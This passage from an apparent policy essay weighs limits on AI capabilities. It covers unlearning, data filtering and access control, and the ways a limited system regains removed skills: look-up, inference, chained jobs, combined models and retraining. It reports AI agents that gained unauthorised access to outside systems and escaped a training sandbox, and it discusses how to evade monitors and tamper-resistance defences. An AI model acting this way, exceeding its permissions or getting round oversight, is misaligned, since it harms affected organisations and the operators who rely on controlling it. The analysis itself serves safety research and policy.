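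However, Anthropic's safeguards seem to stop some misuse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons, though we can't infer from blocked attempts how many others succeeded.

### Whether anyone can verify good motives

Controlling access doesn't help if the model misbehaves while working for a trusted user. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

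The incidents seem rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. However, its first, smaller search missed one of the four incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes part of the problem to poor operational security. It also attributes it to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and gives this explanation for AISI's tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real organisations. In all these cases the people running the model had a legitimate purpose, so checking their identity would have made no difference.

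To rely on an AI's motives, people need some way to tell whether training has produced good ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to show this with several arguments, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report.

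In METR's October assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

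The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it did neither.

The finding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave capabilities intact. METR judges that the models are safe mostly because there is a lot they can't do. That protection will weaken as the models improve, and so far neither motives nor monitoring seems strong enough to replace it.

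Better tests might fill the gap, but models may recognise them as tests. METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them.

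The models may still have good motives, and training that makes a model honest most of the time probably prevents a lot of ordinary harm. But an operator can check an agent's permissions to confirm that it has no access to a bank account, and there is no equally simple way to check its motives.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this position, because the developer can't vet the people who download a model or stop them from removing its refusals. If a developer wants to keep hacking skill away from criminals, withholding the weights is probably safer than removing the skill, which Moonshot tried with limited success.

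A company that restricts access to its own model can't make other companies do the same. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Restricted access may therefore give defenders less than a year's head start. That still helps in computer security, because once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, whatever model they use later. It would help much less in biology, because people can't become immune to a virus that nobody has made yet.

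### Limits as a way to buy time

Limits could also give researchers time to learn how to produce and verify good motives, which is why Carlsmith supports restraint. His essay is mainly about slowing AI development, so it applies more to caps on overall intelligence than to removing a single skill. He argues that people who accept that survival might require a slowdown, but oppose any slowdown, are in effect planning to die if one proves necessary.

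He also answers the objection about rivals. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it and 60% if its rival builds it first, while the eventual risk is 10% if neither rushes. If the first country expects its rival to rush, it has a reason to rush too, since this lowers the risk by ten percentage points and gives it more influence over the future. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

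With payoffs like these, each country does best by holding back if the other does too. The example shows that restraint can be rational even when a country has a rival. It doesn't refute the objection about rivals, because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

He also takes the costs of restraint seriously. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people (0.75%) die each year, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He assumes that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers add a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both the yearly deaths and this existential risk, he thinks delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by enough each year. He puts that threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending partly on how much weight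 future generations get.

He thinks research could easily achieve this for at least a few years. For example, three years of work might reduce the danger from 20% to 11%, or three percentage points a year. If further work then reduced it by only 0.05 points a year, more delay would no longer be worthwhile by this standard. Demanding a formal proof of safety before development resumed could therefore do more harm than good.

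Carlsmith worries more about politics than about delay. Enforcing an international slowdown could concentrate dangerous amounts of power in one country or project, and democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He also suspects that Aguirre's Tool AI would sacrifice more of the benefits than its supporters hope.

A slowdown would probably not last long either. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in

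8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months,

and one with a hundredth would need about 53 months. A pause should slow this progress, but enforcing limits on research is much harder than finding large data centres. He therefore expects restraint to buy a few years more easily than a few decades, and wants researchers to spend them on alignment, with AI doing much of the work. He rejects the view that they should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

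### When it would be better to keep capabilities whole

Leaving dangerous knowledge in a model makes sense only if access control stops nearly every attacker, the weights stay secret, and the usefulness preserved justifies the remaining risk. This seems plausible for hacking, because removing the skill makes the model worse at programming and doesn't work well. It is much less plausible for pathogens, because filters have barely reduced usefulness for most users in experiments so far, and a single failure of access control could be catastrophic.

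Developers could justify leaving an agent's planning horizon unlimited only if they knew its long-term aims were good before trusting it with long projects. Good behaviour in tests isn't enough to show this.

People would not need to limit a system's speed, memory or hidden reasoning if they could verify its motives directly, or if reliable monitors could keep up with it at full speed and detect plans it never writes down.

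An agent with unrestricted permissions would have to respect its operators' intentions even when the operators make mistakes, such as connecting a test to the real internet. Claude models failed to respect those intentions in the four incidents. There is little reason to grant permissions that an agent's job doesn't require, since even a perfectly motivated agent gains nothing from them.

The case for keeping capabilities is strongest when the alternative is a cap on overall intelligence, because that limit gives up the most usefulness. Even then, the case holds only if methods for producing and checking good motives improve at least as fast as the models, stronger models reduce other dangers by more than they add, or rivals are so certain to go ahead that a cap would gain no useful time.

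## Whether a limited system can regain what was removed

Removing a dangerous capability may not work, because the system or its users could find another way to do the same thing. For example, an agent that can't make payments but can send email could ask the accounts department to pay. This is substitution, the use of a capability the developer left free to make up for one that was limited. A limit removes risk only if no remaining capability can do the same thing about as easily.

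Suppose an untrained person wants a piece of dangerous biology. Asking a model takes 1 hour, searching the literature with the model's help takes 3, and retraining the model takes 50. (These figures are invented.) The person takes the cheapest route, so the effort is

min(1, 3, 50) = 1 hour.

How much a limit achieves depends on which other routes are open. If the developer removes only the knowledge, the effort rises to 3 hours, because searching takes 3 hours and retraining takes 50. Blocking only the search changes nothing, because the model still answers the question. Doing both leaves only retraining, at 50 hours.

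### Looking up what the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could make up for filtered knowledge by reading. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biological threats, which another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a layperson without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

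The test was easy because each abstract contained the answer. On a real project, someone also has to know which papers matter and notice when two of them conflict. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts search their own field better than laypeople do. They expect models that know a field to search it better too, but know of no direct test on large models.

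O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find a text through a model's search tool could also find it without the model, so the model may not help much. This seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining dozens of papers. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several textbooks.

Circuit breaking, the unlearning technique that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, did stop models from using the abstracts. It disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, so it works even when the text comes from outside the model. But when the researchers retrained the models and then showed them the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

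A company that runs its own model can more simply keep virology papers out of the search results. But the user of an open-weight model chooses the search tool, and Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard against look-up that still works after retraining.

### Inferring it from what remains

Bostrom warns that a strong AI could infer a lot from very little, which suggests that it might not stay ignorant even without a search tool. One commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed an AI that would never see a line of program code, so that it couldn't break into computers or rewrite itself. Another replied that this could be impossible, because understanding structure is probably an integral part of general intelligence.

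Language models can make such inferences to some extent. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained on scattered hints about an unnamed city inferred that the city was Paris and used this in other tasks, without writing out its reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after learning facts about invented chatbots, could infer which of them had produced certain examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

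Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 famous algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Then they gave the models programming problems that called for the missing algorithm and let them run code and revise failed attempts. The table gives the results for the two models that reason before answering.

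| Help given | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: successful attempts | Algorithms recovered at least once | Gemma-4-12B: successful attempts | Algorithms recovered at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 10 of 20 | 35.2% | 11 of 20 |
| The general idea | 38.8% | 13 of 20 | 40.5% | 14 of 20 |
| Step-by-step description | 72.5% | 20 of 20 | 73.2% | 20 of 20 |

Without help, none of the three models recovered any of the six hardest algorithms. The models may have inferred less than their successes suggest, since unlearning can leave traces of what was removed. The failures are weak evidence about larger models, some of which now find new results in mathematics. The effect of the hints matters for safety because a model that can't work out a procedure alone may manage it after looking up a description.

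A model can also learn much of a skill from related material. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which nobody gives check, then showed them the first check in new games. Choosing among the legal replies, these models picked the one the player had actually made in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. The models had evidently learned from ordinary positions which replies were good.

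They learned less about the rule that a player must answer a check. In a related experiment, a model read games with checks but was not trained on the replies. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model.

Inference is therefore a bigger threat to limits on programming and hacking than to limits on biology. A model can reason its way to an algorithm and run it to see whether it works. It can't deduce from the rest of science how a particular virus behaves, and Luuk argues that new knowledge of this kind needs experiments.

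### Joining short tasks into a long one

An operator can end every job after an hour, but a user can split a 40-hour project into 40 jobs and pass notes from each to the next. If each job succeeds 98% of the time and nobody checks the results, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

If the user can spot every failure and retry each failed job once, each job succeeds with probability 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996, and the chain succeeds about 98% of the time. Users can therefore get around the cap easily by chaining jobs in software, where a test can catch most failures, but much less easily in work that is hard to check.

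A chain of short jobs restores an AI's ability to finish long projects but doesn't give it long-term aims within each job. Those aims come from whoever plans the chain. If a second AI does the planning, giving the first a short horizon achieves little unless the second has a short horizon too.

An agent can combine short tasks into a longer one only if something carries over between them, such as a file or a message to its next session. A cap on task length therefore needs a limit on memory as well.

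### Combining models

A user can also divide the work between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts. They gave the difficult but harmless parts to a strong model that refuses malicious requests, and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that complies with them. Together the models produced hacking scripts, insecure code and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either could alone. The strong model never produced anything malicious, so a monitor that checked only its output would not have detected the misuse.

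The weaker partner has become much stronger since then. By mid-2026, estimates put the best open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

The same division works for knowledge. A highly capable model that was never trained on virology could reason about facts supplied by an older, unfiltered model. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Even if developers filtered every new model, people could therefore still get facts from the old ones, though only the facts those models contain.

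### Retraining after unlearning

Anyone with a model's weights can also try to train the missing skill back in. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to restore the knowledge by changing the model's weights or activations. Every method failed against at least one attack, and 16 steps of retraining were enough to undo leading methods. The table shows four of the eight methods. Random guessing would score 25% on the biology test.

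| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After the most effective tampering | Quality of conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

TAR, a method designed to resist retraining, held up best, but it left the model barely able to converse. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, developers often report that such defences withstand retraining on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

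Unlearned knowledge can return even when later training doesn't target it. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data knew no more about biological threats than before. Marosi and Antal found the same contrast in chess. They made some models unlearn how to answer a check, then continued training them without any examples of that skill. Within 12 steps the skill had largely returned, while models that had never learned it hardly changed.

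### Retraining after filtering

Filtered models never learned the subject, so retraining has to teach it to them from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as the unlearned models did.

Other experiments found a smaller advantage for filtering over unlearning. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much as one that had unlearned medicine, and a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much.

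The absolute amounts can also be tiny. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the same measure on models with about a billion parameters. The filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about 0.0005% of its original training text. This is compatible with the result for biological threats because the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict the style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them.

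Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger defence. Once every 50 steps of the original training, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. The resulting model needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up, but that was still only 2.09 million, or a few dozen books. Performance on general text fell very little, though performance on biology fell somewhat more than under filtering alone.

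In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering gives much protection. They retrained the published *Deep Ignorance* models on hazardous-biology questions for 293 steps. The unfiltered model then answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the filtered one 58.5%. They next made a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and didn't affect its answers. When they retrained it again, it reached 69.3%.

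However, a model can do well on the questions it trained on by memorising them. On questions kept out of training, the altered filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so some of the advantage may be real. With three runs of each, the difference could also be chance. The result is a good reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guarantee, but the test is too small to show that filtering is useless.

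Computing power is usually a minor obstacle for an attacker. The longest retraining by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and Casper and colleagues think that thousands of training steps might cost only tens of dollars. A model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need far more hardware, but the main difficulty at any size is probably finding good training material. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they cover relatively harmless knowledge.

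An attacker who already has the right documents may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can use them if they are included in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

### Cheaper recovery in stronger models

Marosi and Antal found that models regain a withheld skill more cheaply as they improve at everything else. They measured how far a chess model falls behind when it gets no training on replies to check. Its odds of choosing a legal reply, divided by the odds for a normally trained model with the same general ability, are

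τ / (1 + τ)

where τ is what the rest of the training contributes to the skill, relative to what its own examples add. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.014, so the ratio fell from 13% to 1.4%. The better the model was at chess in general, the further behind it was at answering checks.

But it also needed less training to catch up. Each time the normally trained model's odds grew by a factor of about 2.7, the training needed to teach the deprived model the skill fell roughly tenfold. This held for chess and for facts and grammar in web text, once the models were good enough. For molecules written as text, the training needed fell fourfold. Rathi and Radford's filters also had a larger effect on larger models, and retraining those models undid the effect with a smaller share of the original training text.

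The training text for a 7-billion-parameter model contained only 3% of the usual material on the programming language Rust. At first, 18% of the Rust programs the model wrote would compile, against 45% for an unfiltered model. Marosi and Antal then continued training on unfiltered text, in which Rust is rare. After additional training equal to 13% of the original amount, 37% of its Rust programs compiled, against 41% for the unfiltered model. This much computing would be a lot for a small group but not for a company.

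Test scores are a poor guide to how easily a model can regain a missing skill. Among models that scored almost nothing on the skill, the score predicted which of two would regain it more easily only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer therefore can't conclude from a filtered model's failure on a virology exam that it would be slow to learn virology.

Filtering a skill out of the training data still worked better than removing it afterwards. Chess models that had never learned to answer a check needed 5 to 20 times as much retraining to gain the skill as models that had learned and lost it. If Maier is right that Kimi K3.1 Pro shares its base with Kimi K3, then whatever that base learned about hacking would probably return quickly in K3.1 Pro with retraining.

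### Who does the recovering

A hostile user of an open-weight model can try all of these routes. Only limits inside the model slow such a user down, and developers seldom say by how much. Casper and colleagues know of one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile retraining before release. They also say that filtering was ineffective for that model.

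An ordinary company can restore a dangerous capability without meaning to. It adapts a model to its own documents, adds web search and lets the model keep notes, because each of these makes the model more useful. The adaptation can undo unlearning, and the search tool can supply what a filter removed. Clear warnings from the developer would help, since an insurance company, for example, can exclude virology from its search tool without making the tool less useful to it.

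If the system itself has unintended goals, it can recover only what its permissions allow. It needs internet access to look up missing information, and it needs its own weights and a lot of computing power to retrain a copy of itself. Without these, it can only try to work out what was removed by reasoning and use whatever notes it can save. A filter that hides how developers test AI systems would be much more useful for a system in a sealed environment than for an agent with a web browser. Even in a sealed environment, this protection weakens as models become more capable, because they get better at inferring what was hidden.

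### Limits that work only in pairs

Most limits have a gap that a second limit could close or at least narrow.

| Limit | What defeats it | Second limit that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered knowledge | Look-up, or longer retraining | Control over what the system can read, with the weights kept private |
| Unlearned knowledge | Brief retraining, even on harmless text | Private weights, and a new test after every adaptation |
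| Short planning horizon | A person or another AI that plans the chain | The same horizon for any AI that plans, and human approval of the overall plan |
| Cap on task length | Many short jobs joined by notes | Deletion of notes between jobs |
| No memory between sessions | Files or messages that the system can find again | Restricted file access and messaging |
| Cap on speed | More copies | A cap on total speed across all copies |
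| Cap on hidden reasoning | Written reasoning that nobody reads | A monitor that reads it and can stop the system |
| Narrow permissions | A person or another agent that acts on the system's behalf | Separate approval for risky actions |
| Cap on pretraining | More reinforcement learning, or several models together | A cap on later training, and monitoring across models |

A developer who tests limits one at a time might reject two that work well together. In the example of the untrained person, blocking the search adds no time by itself and removing the knowledge adds only 2 hours, but doing both adds 49 hours.

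The second limit doesn't always reduce usefulness much further. Vaccine researchers lose the most from a virology filter, and they are also the main people who would miss virology papers in the search results, so removing those papers too would affect few other users. Deleting notes between jobs reduces usefulness more, because it disrupts long projects on every subject.

Most of the second limits stop working once a developer publishes the weights. The developer therefore has to decide whether filtering alone is enough for the most dangerous knowledge, and keep the weights private if it isn't.

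## What the lost usefulness is worth, and who bears it

Even a limit that nobody can get around may take away more usefulness than the added safety justifies. Withholding help with virology hinders a few laboratories, while slowing a system tenfold annoys everyone who uses it. Four common measures for comparing such losses are benchmark scores, the share of real use that a limit affects, money, and months of progress given up. The same limits can rank in very different orders depending on the measure.

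### What each measure misses

Developers mostly report benchmark scores, which are easy to produce and compare. But an average can hide the complete loss of a subject. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, ten of them on virology, and a model answers 90% correctly in every subject. If a filter reduces it to guessing on the virology questions, it gets an average of 2.5 right instead of 9, and its overall score falls by 0.65 points. A model that became slightly worse at everything could lose the same amount. Most users would notice neither change, but a virologist would find the filtered model useless for their work.

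The share of use counts how many real requests a limit affects. This shows how many people would notice, but it gives a request for a recipe the same weight as a question about a tumour.

Measuring usefulness in money takes account of how much people value it. Economists estimate consumer surplus, the amount people would be willing to pay for something beyond what they do pay. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans a surplus of at least $97 billion in 2024. That is the value of having the technology at all, and a limit would remove only part of it. If a limited system kept 98% of the value, the loss would be about $2 billion a year. However, willingness to pay depends on wealth, and this measure leaves out people who benefit without using AI themselves, such as those who receive a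 vaccine that AI helped to design.

A developer's revenue is a worse guide to the value of lost usefulness, because customers can switch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index in September, at 60% of the price. A customer who switched would get a model that scored three points lower and pay 40% less, while the closed lab would lose the whole fee. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Much of that money could move to other companies without customers losing much usefulness.

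Measuring lost usefulness in months of progress works best for a cap on overall intelligence, which delays many abilities at once. But this measure gives every month the same weight, even though a three-month delay matters far more for a vaccine during a pandemic than for a better holiday planner.

### Which limits most users would notice

Chatterji and colleagues studied how people use ChatGPT by sampling one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. Language models sorted the messages so that no researcher read them. By June 2025 people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, and 73% of these were unrelated to paid work. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2% were about programming.

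OpenAI reports that in the first quarter of 2026, the balance between work and other use on consumer accounts followed past trends. The fastest-growing tasks at work included content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval. Someone writing up a patient's visit doesn't need a model that knows how to modify a virus, but would get worse help if a filter also removed ordinary medical knowledge.

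The table gives rough estimates based on the 2025 study. The study did not test any limits, so the middle column is partly guesswork.

| Limit | Consumer messages affected | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out the biology of pathogens | Probably far below 1% | Vaccine researchers and some doctors |
| Removing hacking skill, if programming suffers too | About 4% | Programmers and security staff |
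| A one-hour cap on tasks | Very few | Companies whose coding agents run for days |
| A person's approval for every outside action | Few, since most requests are for text or advice | Offices that run agents overnight |
| No memory between sessions | Unknown, perhaps many | People with long projects |
| Output ten times slower | All | Live services, and anyone waiting for a reply |
| A minimum pretraining loss for future models | None at first | People waiting for what better models could do |

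By this measure, a speed cap is the most costly limit on present use and a pathogen filter one of the cheapest. But a small share of a huge total is still a lot of requests. At the volume of June 2025, 4.2% comes to

0.042 × 2.627 billion ≈ 110 million messages a day.

The study also covers only consumer accounts, as does OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026. Companies use AI differently from consumers. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2% figure for programming with an earlier finding that programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A limit that damaged programming would therefore seem to remove little usefulness in one company's data and a great deal in the other's.

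Habits also change quickly. In the same study, writing fell from 36% of use to 24% while information seeking rose from 14% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The number of users a limit affects today may be a poor guide to the number it will affect in two years, especially if consumers start to delegate long tasks to agents.

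### Whether the value lies in the hard questions

If most requests are simple, a cap on intelligence might sacrifice little usefulness. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, notes that people often ask chatbots for facts, summaries or ideas, and that such tasks very often don't need state-of-the-art intelligence. It recommends matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of the job, which would also save computing power.

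Most of the value may come from a few hard requests. Suppose a company makes 990 easy requests worth 10 cents each and ten hard ones worth $50 each. The easy requests are worth $99 in total and the hard ones $500. A cap that spoiled only the hard requests would affect 1% of all requests but destroy 83% of the value. If each hard request were worth $1, the cap would destroy only 9%. The two groups are worth the same when a hard request is worth 99 times as much as an easy one.

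That ratio is plausible for a company if the hard request is to find a fault that has stopped its factory, but not for someone planning meals.

Customers' choices give some support to the reply. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, was much discussed, but Cloutier and colleagues write that no one used it for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but it fits the idea that customers pay for a model only once it is good enough to finish a job. For the latest improvements, Mozilla's estimates are evidence against the reply. Mozilla considers both open and closed models good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and it expects open models to reach 8-to-12-hour tasks about four months after closed ones. On that estimate, giving up the last four months of progress would mainly hurt people with tasks longer than a working day.

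Matching the model to the job would keep more of the value than capping every model. A company could send its 990 easy requests to a weaker system and the ten hard ones to a stronger system under closer supervision. This reduces opportunities for accidents, since the strong system runs much less often. It does little against misuse unless someone also controls who may send the hard requests, because a criminal's request is likely to be a hard one.

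### How soon others would catch up

A lab that limits itself can keep a capability out of the world only until someone else develops it. The time by which the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this distance in days, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. He took an open-weight model's score and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On 3 December 2026 the results were:

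| Model | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 |

If the leading lab had stopped improving its models that day and open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, anyone could download an equally strong model by about early March 2027. A six-month limit by one lab would keep the capability from criminals for roughly three months. For the other three, the lab's customers would still lose some usefulness, but the limit would reduce only the danger from the lab's own systems.

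The three-month figure is uncertain. The lag grows between open-model releases and shrinks when a new one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, while Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and Ergo was 175. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer. Open-weight developers might also slow down without a leader to learn from.

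How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A lab that withholds a new hacking ability may therefore give defenders about twice as long to prepare as the general figure suggests. But other closed labs, which compete for the same customers, could match the ability much sooner.

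### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI limited itself in autumn 2026 by stopping some of its work. On 20 September, an agent doing an information-retrieval task in a training sandbox, a sealed test environment, found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot through it. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any internal use that gave them access to outside tools.

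Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause was the company's second in three months. The first followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running, so current users lost nothing. The immediate loss fell on OpenAI, including a training run that it decided not to restart. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model to its assigned goals. Constantin reports that in November the company said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, but a lab that abandons a training run must lose some time and money.

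Monitoring is also a continuing expense. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new safety monitoring required about 20% more computing (*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). If this applied to everything the company did, a fixed budget would buy 83% (1/1.2) of the work it bought before. Anthropic saw no need to pause at that time. After incidents involving its own models, however, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, according to 北京商报. That was a smaller step than OpenAI's, but it shows that a company doesn't always use a rival's restraint to get ahead.

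### Why a lab may not move alone

A small example shows how two labs can both want a limit and still not adopt it. Each lab earns 10 units when neither limits its models. The limit reduces the value of a lab's product by 2 units. If only one lab adopts it, customers worth another 4 units move to its rival. Each lab that goes without the limit creates a risk of accidents that costs both labs 3 units, through lawsuits, lost trust or worse. (These numbers are invented.)

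| | Lab B adopts the limit | Lab B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A adopts the limit | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| Lab A doesn't | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B adopts the limit, A gets 11 by refusing it and 8 by adopting it. If B refuses, A gets 4 by refusing and 1 by adopting. A therefore refuses in both cases, and so does B, which leaves them with 4 each when a shared limit would give them 8 each. This is harder to solve than Carlsmith's example of two countries, in which each does best by holding back as long as the other does.

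Let c be the value the limit removes from the product, d the value of the customers who leave, and h the harm that a lab's unlimited models do to the lab itself. A lab will limit itself alone only if

c + d < h,

whereas both labs prefer a shared limit to none whenever c < 2h. Here c + d is 6 and h is 3, so neither moves alone, but c is well below 2h.

The condition helps explain why some limits need an agreement and others don't. Filtering out the biology of pathogens removes little that most customers want, so c and d are both small and a lab can do it alone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call shared filters an area of mutual interest, because they are easy to share and no developer benefits from instructions for bioweapons in its training text. A cap on overall intelligence makes c and d large, so one lab could hardly keep it up for long if its rivals didn't follow.

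A government could change the result by fining any lab that goes without the limit. In the example, a fine of more than 3 units makes it worthwhile for both labs to comply. Labs could also agree to keep the limit as long as the others do, but they would need a way to check.

The labs' leaders seemed to recognise this problem in September. Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but that agreement might be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* also casts doubt on whether all the leading developers will agree on a method. Government help looked unlikely then. President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that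 the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Who pays

The cost falls on different people depending on whether one lab adopts a limit or all of them do.

When one lab limits itself, its owners and staff lose the most, because customers who mind the limit can go elsewhere. Some customers can't switch easily. A hospital that has spent a year fitting one company's model into its records system may accept a worse model rather than start again. When every lab adopts the same limit, no lab loses customers to a rival, but users can't switch to a lab without the limit. This shifts some of the loss from developers to users, so labs understandably prefer shared limits. Shared limits may still be worthwhile for users, because they also give users more protection.

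Patients waiting for research may lose the most from a cap on intelligence, and they don't appear in any usage study. Suppose a future model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. If all labs hold back for a year, 10,000 people die whom the treatment would have saved. If only one lab holds back and another finds the treatment three months later than the first would have, 2,500 die. The patients can't object, because nobody yet knows which treatment it would be or whom it would save. The people a limit would save from an engineered pandemic are just as hard to identify, so neither group is likely to have much say in the decision.

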